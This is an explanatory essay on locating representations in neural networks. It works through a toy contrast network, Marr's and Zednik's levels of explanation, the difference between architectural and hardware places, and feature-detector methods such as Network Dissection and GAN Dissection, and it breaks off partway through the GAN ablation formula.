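# Where-questions about neural networks: locating a representation with feature-detectors and with diagnostic classifiers

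## Units, layers and representations in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a sentence. Programmers do not decide what the units between input and output should stand for, so researchers have to find out by experiment what information a trained network holds about its input and which of its parts hold it. They have two tools for this. A feature-detector is a unit, or a small group of units, that responds to one property of the input, such as the presence of a tree. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a second, usually much smaller model that researchers train to predict such a property from the activity inside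 the network. How much either tool reveals about where a representation is located is not obvious, partly because people use the word "represent" for several different things.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

An example network receives a picture in two halves. Two input units hold the brightness of the left and right halves, each as a number between 0 and 1. Three units, A, B and C, receive both numbers. Each multiplies the numbers by the weights of their connections, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The number it passes on is its activation. Unit A has weight 1 for the left half and −1 for the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a negative weight represents inhibition of the receiving unit. Unit B has weight −1 for the left half and 1 for the right, and unit C has weight 1 for both. A final output unit adds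 the activations of A, B and C with weights 1, 1 and 0.

| Brightness (left, right) | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

This network computes contrast, which is how much the two halves differ in brightness, regardless of which is brighter. A, B and C form a layer, meaning a set of units at the same stage of the computation. It is a hidden layer because it lies between the input and the output. The list of the layer's activations for one input is its activation vector. For the first picture, this vector is (0.5, 0, 0.9). In a real network, the vector may have thousands of entries and the weights come from training, so working out a unit's purpose from its weights is harder than it is here.

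A recurrent network takes in a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time, and carries an activation vector, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) gives the basic update as hₜ = tanh(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b). The new state hₜ depends on the current word xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, where U and W are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps information over longer stretches by adding a second vector, the memory cell, and three gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes them, the forget gate f controls how much of the old cell stays, the input gate i how much new content g enters, and the output gate o how much of the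 cell passes into the hidden state. The equations, which *Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015) sets out in full, reduce to cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), where ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the cell is 0.8 after the word "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are". If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0 for that entry, it is still 0.8 when the network reaches the verb. If the output gate for that entry is 0 in the meantime, the matching entry of the hidden state is also 0, and a researcher who records only the hidden state will find no trace of the stored value in that entry.

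The transformer, the architecture behind today's AI assistants, keeps a vector for every position in a text instead of passing the text through a single running state. Each layer adds something to each vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum as a shared channel, the residual stream, that all components read from and write to. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron, a small network like the one worked through above, transforms the vector at its own position. Leaving out the scaling steps, the vector after layer ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ−1 plus the attention output plus the perceptron output. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component contributed, but the total alone is not enough to determine this.

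### What it takes to represent a feature

Here, a feature is a property of the input or the task, such as "tree", "past tense" or "plural subject". Usage varies a good deal, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces some of the confusion to two senses of the word that philosophers distinguish as vehicle and content. The content is what a representation is about, and the vehicle is the internal state that carries it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which makes it a vehicle. In this report "plural subject" is content, and asking where a network represents it means asking which internal state carries it, that is, for its vehicle.

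Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use different criteria for when an internal state counts as a vehicle, which Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort into three levels in *Use and usability*. On the most permissive criterion, an internal state represents anything it depends on statistically, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A more demanding criterion requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. The third requires that the system actually use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank these criteria, since each suits a different kind of research. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) apply a demanding criterion to brains, on which a pattern of activity represents something if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which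 use it to produce successful behaviour.

Representations can be wrong, which is one reason to require more than statistical dependence. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets. If statistical dependence were enough, the area would correctly represent "face or outlet" and never make a mistake. Its response to the outlet becomes an error only when we add that its task is to spot other people. Harding (2023) therefore sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as a representation, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition,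 arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. I think both sides assume that some internal state carries the information, so the question of location doesn't require settling this dispute.

### Decodable, used, located

Someone who says a layer "represents tense" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that tense is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the activations. In the toy network, total brightness is decodable because C equals it. Which half is brighter is also decodable, because A minus B is positive when the left half is brighter and negative when the right half is. Decodability is relative to a decoder. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in such a tangled form that a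 simple linear classifier can pick it out only after later stages have processed them further. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure the dependence between a feature and a response without reference to any decoder. Their sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about a feature s that knowing the response r removes, and it runs from 0 to 1. They also show how this measure can mislead. If all the apples in an experiment are red when ripe and green when unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

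A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that its later computation depends on it. The network does not use total brightness, since setting C to zero, a simple ablation, leaves the output at 0.5 for both pictures. It also does not use which side is brighter, since a picture and its mirror image always produce the same output. Yet setting A to zero changes the output for the first picture from 0.5 to 0, so a unit can affect the output even when a feature decoded with its help does not.

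Trained networks can also contain information that a probe can decode but that the network does not use for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. A comparison set of the same size mixed the tenses. A probe then had to predict the tense of sentences from each network's sentence vectors, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. For one LSTM-based network, the probe reached 82.93 per cent after training on mixed tenses and 82.79 per cent after training on the past tense alone. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, accuracy for the same design fell from 82.48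 to 61.4 per cent when the word vectors started from random values. These are small, old models, and the figures may not carry over to current ones, but showing that information is decodable does not show that a model of any size uses it.

The remaining claim is that one part of the network carries the information and another does not. In the toy network, C carries total brightness and the other two units do not, even jointly: pictures with halves of (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1) produce identical activations in A and B though their totals differ. Contrast needs both A and B. Because such claims are comparative, one way to support them is to try the same decoder on several parts. Baker and colleagues cite the hypothesis that an image-classifying network represents an object's pose in its intermediate layers, because a linear decoder recovers pose there and fails on the input and output layers.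 That would locate information in a particular format. If decoding fails, the information may still be present in another format. Even when decoding succeeds, the network may not use the information, as with total brightness, which C carries but which plays no role in the network's output.

### Local, sparse and distributed representations

How precisely one can locate a representation depends on how many units encode it. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, order neural codes by the fraction of units that are strongly active for any one item. In a local code, each item has its own unit or small set of units, with no overlap between items. They compare this to a computer keyboard without the Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. In a dense distributed code, about half the units are active for a typical item, and one has to read all the units to identify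 the item. The binary codes in which computers store letters work roughly like this, since no single digit identifies the letter. In a sparse code, which lies between these two, each item activates a small subset of the units, and the subsets may overlap.

A layer of ten units, each either on or off, can distinguish 10 items if exactly one unit is on for each item, 45 if two are on, and 252 if five are on. As this capacity grows, a researcher can infer less about the item from finding one unit active. In the two-unit code, each unit is on in 9 of the 45 patterns, so finding it active narrows the item down to nine candidates. In the five-unit code, each unit is on in 126 of the 252 patterns, so finding it active rules out only half of the items.

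In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) define a distributed representation as one in which a pattern over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps to represent many entities. They saw practical advantages in this. For example, if the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically become more likely to predict the same of gorillas. The drawback is that one cannot point to the place where a given memory is stored, because every connection strength helps to store many patterns. Yet they also maintain that different modules handle different kinds of content, and call the resulting representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So a distributed representation can be located in a particular module or layer, but not in a single unit.

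A network can learn local codes without anyone designing them, but which codes it learns has to be determined empirically. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort strings of 500 binary digits into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the rest. Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of hidden units met this criterion. Very few did when the output layer had one unit per class and so was already a local code itself.

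### Directions, and two places to start

A combination of units may track a feature that no single unit tracks. A direction is a weighted sum of units. With weights (1, −1, 0) on A, B and C, the sum shows which half of the picture is brighter; with weights (1, 1, 0), it gives the contrast. Weights (0, 0, 1) give unit C alone, so a single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. The sum is called a direction because its weights define a line through a space in which each unit is an axis and each activation vector is a point. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a linear classifier is such a sum with a threshold added. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability research has moved from units towards directions and similar structures because many units respond to several unrelated concepts. Some researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents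 more features than it has units. Barez and colleagues also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, it may be just one of several ways the model represents refusal, or only part of that representation.

Pohl and colleagues observe that some neuroscience experiments start from a feature and look for the response that represents it, as in the search for brain areas that represent faces, while others start from a response and look for its feature, as in work on what makes a neuron in the visual cortex fire. Work on feature-detectors takes the second approach, starting from a unit. For example, a researcher shows the toy network many pictures, watches C, and concludes that C tracks total brightness. A probe starts from a feature, such as "the left half is brighter", and tests whether it can be decoded from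 the activation vector (A, B, C). In this case it can, and with only three units it is easy to see that A and B are responsible. When the vector has thousands of entries, the same positive result shows that the feature can be decoded from the vector as a whole, but doesn't by itself identify the units responsible.

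## Asking how a network computes and asking where

In the toy network, units A and B together produce the contrast between the two halves of a picture. This partly answers how the network computes contrast and partly answers where. The terms for distinguishing the two questions come from brain research. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a complete explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the representations the system uses and the steps that turn one into the next. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that realise those representations and steps.

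In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) applies this scheme to machine learning by recasting the levels as questions. What- and why-questions belong to the computational level, how-questions to the algorithmic level and where-questions to the implementational level. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a person who does not know the elements that would explain it. A bank clerk, a regulator and an engineer need to explain different things about the same system, so an answer that makes it transparent to one of them may be useless to another.

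### Four questions about one system

| Question | Marr's level | Answer for the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | It outputs the difference in brightness between the two halves, ignoring the sign |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | If its job is to find edges, a large difference is a good sign of one |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | It works out how far left exceeds right and how far right exceeds left, counts negative results as 0, and adds the two |
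| Where does it do it? | Implementational | In whichever physical parts calculate and store A, B and the output |

The answer to a what-question is the function that maps the system's input states to its output states. The answer to a why-question is the regularity in the world that makes that function appropriate. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices instead of multiplying them because of how shops charge for goods. Zednik also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. The photographs showed every friendly tank in sunshine and every enemy tank under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather, a fact that a list of its correct answers would not reveal.

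Answering how- and where-questions requires looking inside the system. In Zednik's notation, a how-question asks for the mediating states s₁, s₂, … sₙ and the transitions sᵢ → sⱼ that lead from input to output. A where-question asks for the physical components p₁, p₂, … pₘ that realise those states and perform those transitions. The number of components can differ from the number of states, since one component may realise several states and several components may together realise one state.

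Different sequences of states can compute the same function. Another network might find the contrast by identifying the larger brightness and subtracting the smaller one from it. For the picture with halves of 0.7 and 0.2, it would calculate 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, while the toy network calculates 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

Zednik's main example is a system that assesses loan risk. It takes in an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a number such as 0.794, which a bank employee reads as a fairly high risk. Zednik supposes that the system combines the inputs into intermediate categories, rather than just adding them up, and he compares these categories to character traits such as "foolhardy". An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might seem unremarkable to a bank employee, but the system might put them in this category and rate them as risky. An engineer who discovers the category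 and its effect on the rating has much of the answer to the how-question.

This engineer may not know where the computation happens. The bank could run the same trained model on a server in its basement or on a rented one abroad, and the category would affect the rating in the same way. A technician might trace the computation to one machine without learning that the system has a category for foolhardy applicants. So we can answer either question without answering the other.

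### The dispute over whether implementation matters

For a long time, many cognitive scientists thought where-questions contributed little to explaining the mind. Zednik cites Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) as an example. The main argument for this view is an analogy with computers. One program can run on machines with very different parts, and its rules and data explain its output equally well on all of them. If thinking consists of running a program, then a psychologist needs to know little about neurons, just as someone fixing a wrong total in a spreadsheet rarely needs to know about the transistors it runs on.

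On this view, as Maley (2021) describes it in *The physicality of representation*, researchers can study representations and algorithms without studying the medium that implements them, although a complete explanation needs all three levels. Neuroscientists still disagree about this. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) defend the position in their title, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, in a response to their colleague György Buzsáki on how neuroscience and psychology relate.

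Philosophers who defend where-questions usually appeal to mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a phenomenon by describing a mechanism's parts, what each does and how they fit together. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe two strategies for finding such explanations. Decomposition breaks a capacity down into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. In the toy network, decomposition would split contrast into two one-sided differences and a sum, and localisation would assign the differences to A and B and the sum to the output unit.

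Localisation matters on this view because it helps to rule out wrong answers to the how-question. Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* discusses the philosopher Robert Cummins's claim that alternative ways of interpreting a system as running a program do not compete with one another. Critics accused Cummins of being unable to distinguish how a system works from how it might work. Zednik thinks the accusation unfair, because Cummins also required an interpretation to reflect the causal steps between input and output. But Zednik agrees with the critics that a good model has to match the real mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) call models of cognition "mechanism sketches", meaning that they describe a mechanism correctly but leave gaps for later research to fill. Harbecke (2020), in *The methodological role of mechanistic-computational models in cognitive science*, similarly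 holds that a model explains a cognitive system to the extent that it connects several levels of the mechanism.

The two ways of computing contrast show why this argument is persuasive. Inputs and outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses, but the toy network's hidden layer settles the question. Its activations are 0.5, 0 and 0.9, so no unit holds the larger brightness, 0.7, or the smaller one, 0.2. The larger value can still be decoded as half the sum of the three activations. But this sum includes C, and the output does not depend on C, so the network is not finding the larger value and subtracting from it.

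Some successful models, however, contain elements that correspond to nothing in the brain. A 1992 model of object recognition by John Hummel and Irving Biederman includes links that carry signals at infinite speed. Daniel Weiskopf (2011) argued that the modellers had no clear intention of replacing these links, because the links let them study what synchronised firing contributes on its own. Zednik answers that the links make the model easier to understand but leave out other causes, and that researchers will have to replace them once they want to explain details such as reaction times. This seems right for a model meant to predict reaction times. But a model can evidently explain one aspect of a capacity well before anyone can locate all its elements in the brain.

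Mechanistic philosophers also warn against expecting each operation to match a single part. Zednik cites Bechtel and Richardson, who say that one step of a process seldom corresponds to exactly one physical structure, and Catherine Stinson (2016), who says that functional boundaries in the brain often cut across physical ones. A researcher who expects one part per operation could overlook an operation that involves many parts, or identify only one of the several operations a part contributes to. Zednik concludes that researchers should consider how a process may be distributed, but still thinks where-questions are worth asking.

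### Architectural places and hardware places

So far "where" has referred both to units in a network and to servers in a basement. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik uses it to refer to hardware. For him, a feature-detector must respond reliably and more or less uniquely to its feature and affect the output. He grants that finding feature-detectors can answer a where-question, but only if they occupy relatively few units and those units are built in neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips with circuits modelled on neurons. If such a chip has a separate circuit for each unit, finding the unit that detects trees also means finding a piece of the chip. An engineer could then remove that circuit and get the same effect as setting the unit's activation to zero. If several units took turns on the same circuit, removing it would disable all of them.

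Ordinary processors have no separate circuit for each unit. Most large networks run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which compute a whole layer at once by multiplying a table of weights by an activation vector. Software splits the multiplication into blocks and distributes them among the chip's processing cores. The activation of unit 1,204 of layer 6 is a number that some core calculates and writes to a memory address. The next time the network runs, both the core and the address may be different, but the unit is still number 1,204 of layer 6 in the description of the network.

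This position is an architectural place, meaning a part named in the network's description, such as a layer, a component or a unit. A hardware place is a physical part of the machine that runs the network. Interpretability researchers generally mean architectural places. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), for example, reviews methods that look for representations in neurons, layers and attention heads, and none of these methods requires knowing which chip ran the computation. Zednik's handbook chapter takes where-questions to be about the "component parts" that carry out a mechanism's operations, a wording that would also allow for architectural places. His later paper on AI, however, equates these parts with hardware.

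Zednik kept this equation as he revised the paper. His first draft, subtitled *A General-Purpose Recipe for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, has almost the same definition of where-questions and the same condition about neuromorphic hardware. The later preprint adds that how- and where-questions require looking inside the system. *Philosophy & Technology* published *Solving the Black Box Problem* online in 2019 and in its June 2021 issue. The preprint's abstract describes the framework as modelled on Marr's account, whereas the published abstract mentions only "accounts of explanation in cognitive science", though "levels of analysis" is still a keyword. The published abstract also refers to visualising feature-detectors, while the preprint's refers to identifying them. Neither abstract defines "where", and the hardware definition and the neuromorphic condition come from the preprint's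 text.

Distinguishing the two kinds of place removes some of the disagreement over implementation. The argument that one program can run on many machines is a good reason to ignore hardware places when explaining how a network computes. Copying a trained network from one GPU to another changes all its hardware places, but its activations stay the same apart from small rounding differences. The argument does not apply to architectural places, because the units and their connections are copied too. The mechanistic philosophers need to know what causal role each part plays, and in an artificial network they can learn this by recording and changing units. In a brain, the two kinds of place are hard to separate because a neuron is both a part of the network and a physical object, which may be why a debate that began with brains did not need separate terms for them.

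Zednik's comparison of the two methods also depends on which kind of place counts as an answer. If an architectural place is enough, a single-unit feature-detector answers a where-question on any computer, and the condition about neuromorphic hardware is unnecessary. A probe that reads one layer would also locate the representation, at least to that layer, which is often large, although Zednik holds that a probe can show only that a representation is somewhere in the system.

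### Whether a unit belongs to the algorithm or the implementation

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about which level a unit belongs to. Zednik regards a neuron in a brain as a physical structure, so finding a process there answers a where-question. He treats an artificial unit as one of the system's variables, so finding what it responds to answers a how-question. That finding would also answer a where-question only if the network ran on special hardware.

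Davies and Khakzar also place units above the implementational level, but they divide the work into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation studies what a network represents, for example by searching for the meaning of a single neuron. Algorithmic interpretation studies what operations the network performs on those representations, for example by looking for circuits, which are parts of the network's graph of connections that together carry out some operation. Both kinds of interpretation belong to Marr's level of representations and algorithms. Davies and Khakzar use "implementation" to mean the realisation of representations and algorithms in "a physical or software medium".

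They contrast this with the scheme of Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, who applied Marr's levels to Deep Q-Networks, a type of network that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In that scheme, the computational level is the task of choosing rewarding actions, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level includes the network's architecture and training settings. Davies and Khakzar object that such a scheme describes how people train a network but not what the trained network represents. They add that without interpretation, Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network, with its activation vectors as the representations and the whole computation from input to output as the algorithm.

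Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what each scheme is meant to explain. If the algorithm is "learn which actions bring reward", the choice of network is one way of carrying it out, so it makes sense to call that choice implementation. If the algorithm is "add the two one-sided differences", units A and B implement it. But for an engineer running the toy network on a chip, A and B are part of the program, and the chip is the implementation. The same unit can therefore be part of the implementation under one description and part of the algorithm under another. It has no definite level until we specify the description, but it does have a definite place in the architecture and in the hardware.

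Analog computers may be an exception. They represent a quantity by a physical magnitude that varies with it, such as a voltage. Maley argues that the algorithmic and implementational levels merge in these computers, because the representation is not separate from its physical realisation. If he is right, then in an analog neuromorphic chip that stores a unit's activation as a voltage, finding the state that carries a feature would largely mean finding its physical location. Zednik's neuromorphic condition fits this kind of machine best.

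### A proposal for localised hardware

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) want to change the hardware to make localisation easier. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, they propose machines whose nodes exchange less information than the chips in a GPU cluster but can each compute more complicated functions. They argue that such machines could be fundamentally easier to interpret than today's neural networks while remaining competitive on smaller datasets.

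Seet and colleagues reason by analogy with models that are easy to interpret. A generalised additive model computes its output as y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where β₀ is a constant and each f is a smooth curve that depends on one input. If a bank used such a model for loans, an employee could see how much an applicant's income had added to the risk. This becomes harder if the effect of income depends on age, because the model then needs an extra term that takes both inputs. Twenty inputs allow 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Additive models leave out most of these combinations, whereas neural networks mix their inputs freely. Seet and colleagues call models that keep features apart "localised".

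They next argue that hardware has encouraged the mixing. The power a processor consumes rises with at least the cube of its clock speed, so doubling the speed takes at least eight times the power. Chipmakers therefore turned to performing many calculations at once, which suits neural networks better than decision trees, a kind of model that is easy to interpret. Fast connections between GPUs and memory also make it practical to train networks with densely connected layers. If communication were slower and more limited, designers would have to keep features apart and make each node do more. They cite the brain as a precedent, since its neurons communicate far more slowly than electronic circuits.

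Seet and colleagues survey possible technologies and find none that is ready. They rate digital and analogue electronics low on how much a node can compute for a given amount of communication. Electrochemical, chemical and molecular mechanical devices rate higher, but all three are still speculative. Large mechanical computers exist and also rate high on this measure, but they are slow and waste energy. Seet and colleagues also doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, and suggest that taxes on data centres that use a lot of energy might help if the new machines used less power.

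The paper contains no experiment, and nobody has tested the proposal at large scale. The nearest evidence it cites comes from a training method by Ziming Liu and colleagues that penalises long connections between units. The resulting networks were more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small. Seet and colleagues point out that the units' positions in this method are assigned arbitrarily and are not physical locations. This weakens their case for new hardware, because it means ordinary computers can already run networks with a more localised architecture.

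The analogy has a gap because additive models and machines with slow connections are localised in different senses. An additive model's terms do not mix features, and it runs well on a GPU. In a machine with slow connections, the nodes can exchange only a little information. This would limit mixing between nodes but not within a node, and the proposal makes the nodes more powerful. Seet and colleagues want to discourage complicated interactions by penalising them, but a designer could do that on existing hardware too.

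They also concede that the brain is not interpretable in the sense they want. They attribute this less to its localised structure than to its neurons computing functions that do not match those people use in mathematics. Still, doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating a particular region of the brain, so knowing where to intervene can be useful before anyone knows how the region works.

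## Feature-detectors and what they show about location

Zednik defines a feature-detector as a unit or group of units that is sensitive (it responds reliably when the feature is present), relatively unique (no other units are similarly sensitive) and causally efficacious (it significantly influences the network's output). The third condition requires a causal test, similar to stimulating a brain region and watching what the patient does.

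Each condition strengthens the claim about location. Suppose a researcher finds that unit 12 in some layer responds to trees. Sensitivity alone shows that unit 12 is one place that carries information about trees, and there could be many others. If the researcher checks the other units and none responds to trees, unit 12 is the only place, at least among single units. It might still have no effect on the output, like unit C in the toy network. If switching unit 12 off changes the output, the network also uses it.

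Uniqueness is hard to establish, because several units can jointly carry a feature that none of them carries alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding all the individually selective neurons. If the same were true of trees in the network, unit 12 would be the only unit that detects trees on its own, but other units would jointly carry information about them.

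Causal efficacy also needs to be stated more carefully. In the toy network, unit A meets all three conditions for the feature "left half brighter", since it alone is active exactly when that feature is present, and ablating it changes the output. Yet the network does not use this feature. To show that a network uses a feature, an experiment therefore has to show that the unit's effect on the output has something to do with the feature.

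### Measuring sensitivity with Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure what each unit in a convolutional network is sensitive to. Each unit applies the same small table of weights at every position in an image, so it produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, instead of a single number. The map shows where in the image the unit responds, not where the unit is in the network.

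The method needs pictures in which people have already marked the features. Bau and colleagues combined several existing collections into one dataset with about 1,200 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. The method then treats each unit as a detector of those pixels.

It first sets a threshold Tₖ for each unit k, such that the unit's activation exceeds Tₖ at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures. Because the threshold is relative, units with large activations and units with small ones are comparable. The method then enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the activation reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region, M. Finally, it compares M with the region L that people labelled with a concept, using a score called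 intersection over union:

IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M or L or both)

The totals run over all the pictures that have labels of the relevant kind. Here is an invented example with two pictures and the concept "lamp":

| Picture | Active region | Labelled "lamp" | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on a desk | 300 | 500 | 200 | 600 |
| Bright window, no lamp | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
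| Total | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 |

The score is 200/700, or about 0.29. It is below 1, the score for a perfect match, because the unit missed 300 lamp pixels and was active at 200 pixels without a lamp.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and they label it with the concept that scores highest. How strict this cut-off is depends on the size of the feature. If sky filled 10 per cent of the dataset, a unit that responded only to sky could score only about 0.05, because its active region covers 0.5 per cent. For a feature that covers 0.5 per cent, a unit would pass if about 8 per cent of its active region overlapped the feature, which is roughly fifteen times what chance would produce. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ten units from one layer that match houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes, with scores from 0.087 to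 0.293.

Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors found but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the method to compare networks, which was the study's main purpose. But the cut-off determines which units count as detectors, so the method is less reliable for locating one feature in one network.

"Network Dissection" also checked its labels against human judgement in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted the method's label for 71 per cent of these units, compared with 91 per cent for labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the method's labels, because the dataset has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. A unit can therefore respond to something the dataset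 has no label for.

*Network Dissection* also reports the number of "unique detectors" in a layer, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. Ten lamp units would count once, so this number doesn't measure uniqueness in Zednik's sense. Testing his condition would mean counting how many units match lamps.

### Rotating a layer's axes

A unit with a high score might not be special. A layer with 256 units also has infinitely many other directions, each a weighted combination of units. If most of these directions matched some concept, a match for a single unit would be unsurprising and would tell us little about how the network organises its information. Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units.

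Bau and colleagues tested this idea on the same layer of AlexNet. They multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix, which turns the space without stretching it, and treated each new axis as a unit. When they ran their method again, they found detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, though smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

The rotation destroyed no information. If the original layer's activation vector is r, the rotated one is Qr, and multiplying by the reverse rotation Qᵀ recovers r. A network that reversed the rotation before its next layer would classify every picture as before. The 80 per cent drop therefore came entirely from measuring along different axes.

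Rotating the toy network's axes for A and B by 45 degrees shows how this affects claims about location. The rotation gives two new values, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2.

| Brightness (left, right) | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (A − B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.354 | −0.354 |

On the original axes, computing the contrast takes both units. On the new axes, the contrast is just the first value times √2, and the sign of the second value shows which half is brighter. Both pairs of numbers contain the same information, but someone counting detectors would find contrast spread over two units on the original axes and concentrated on one of the new axes.

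There are reasons to give a network's own axes priority. The toy network sets negative sums to zero separately for each unit, so a hidden unit could not pass on the value −0.354. AlexNet uses the same rule, which may be why training lines concepts up with units. The rotation experiment also supports this priority empirically, and a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. But random axes are a weak baseline, and the experiment does not test whether a carefully chosen direction would match a concept better than the best unit does.

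Some researchers no longer treat single neurons as special. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number computed from the network's input, including a weighted combination of neurons. Under that definition, a rotation just replaces one set of units with another, and "there is a unit for lamps" no longer implies that a single neuron responds to lamps.

### Switching units off and on

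A high overlap score doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether units are used in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make realistic pictures. A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a second network that learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. Zednik uses this study as his main example of feature-detectors, though he notes that its units are, strictly speaking, "feature-generators", because they help produce trees rather than recognise them.

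Each layer of a generator must contain all the information about the objects in the finished picture, because the later layers make the picture from that layer's output alone. Bau and colleagues therefore assumed the information was present and asked whether a small set of units controlled each kind of object.

They first looked for units that matched objects, as in *Network Dissection*. People could not label every generated picture, so a separate image-labelling network marked the pixels that showed trees, doors and other objects. Instead of the fixed 0.5 per cent threshold, they used the one that made each unit most informative about the object. In a network that generates dining rooms, the unit that best matched tables scored 0.34, and a sofa unit in a living-room network scored 0.29.

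Each unit was one of many in its layer that matched the same object. In the dining-room layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas. If these features have a location, it is a group of units, about 6 per cent of the dining-room layer for tables and 13 per cent of the living-room layer for sofas. Most matches for objects were in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and the units in the later layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

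The study also shows how easily a researcher can misjudge what a unit is sensitive to. People who saw the 20 pictures that activated one unit most strongly labelled the unit "sofa", but in a sample of 1,000 pictures it was active on ceilings more often than on sofas.

To test causal efficacy for trees, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units in a church-generating network to zero and counted how many tree pixels remained. They also did the reverse, forcing the units to the average activation they have where trees appear. The average causal effect compares the two results:

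effect = (share of tree pixels with units on − share with units off) / normal share of tree pixels

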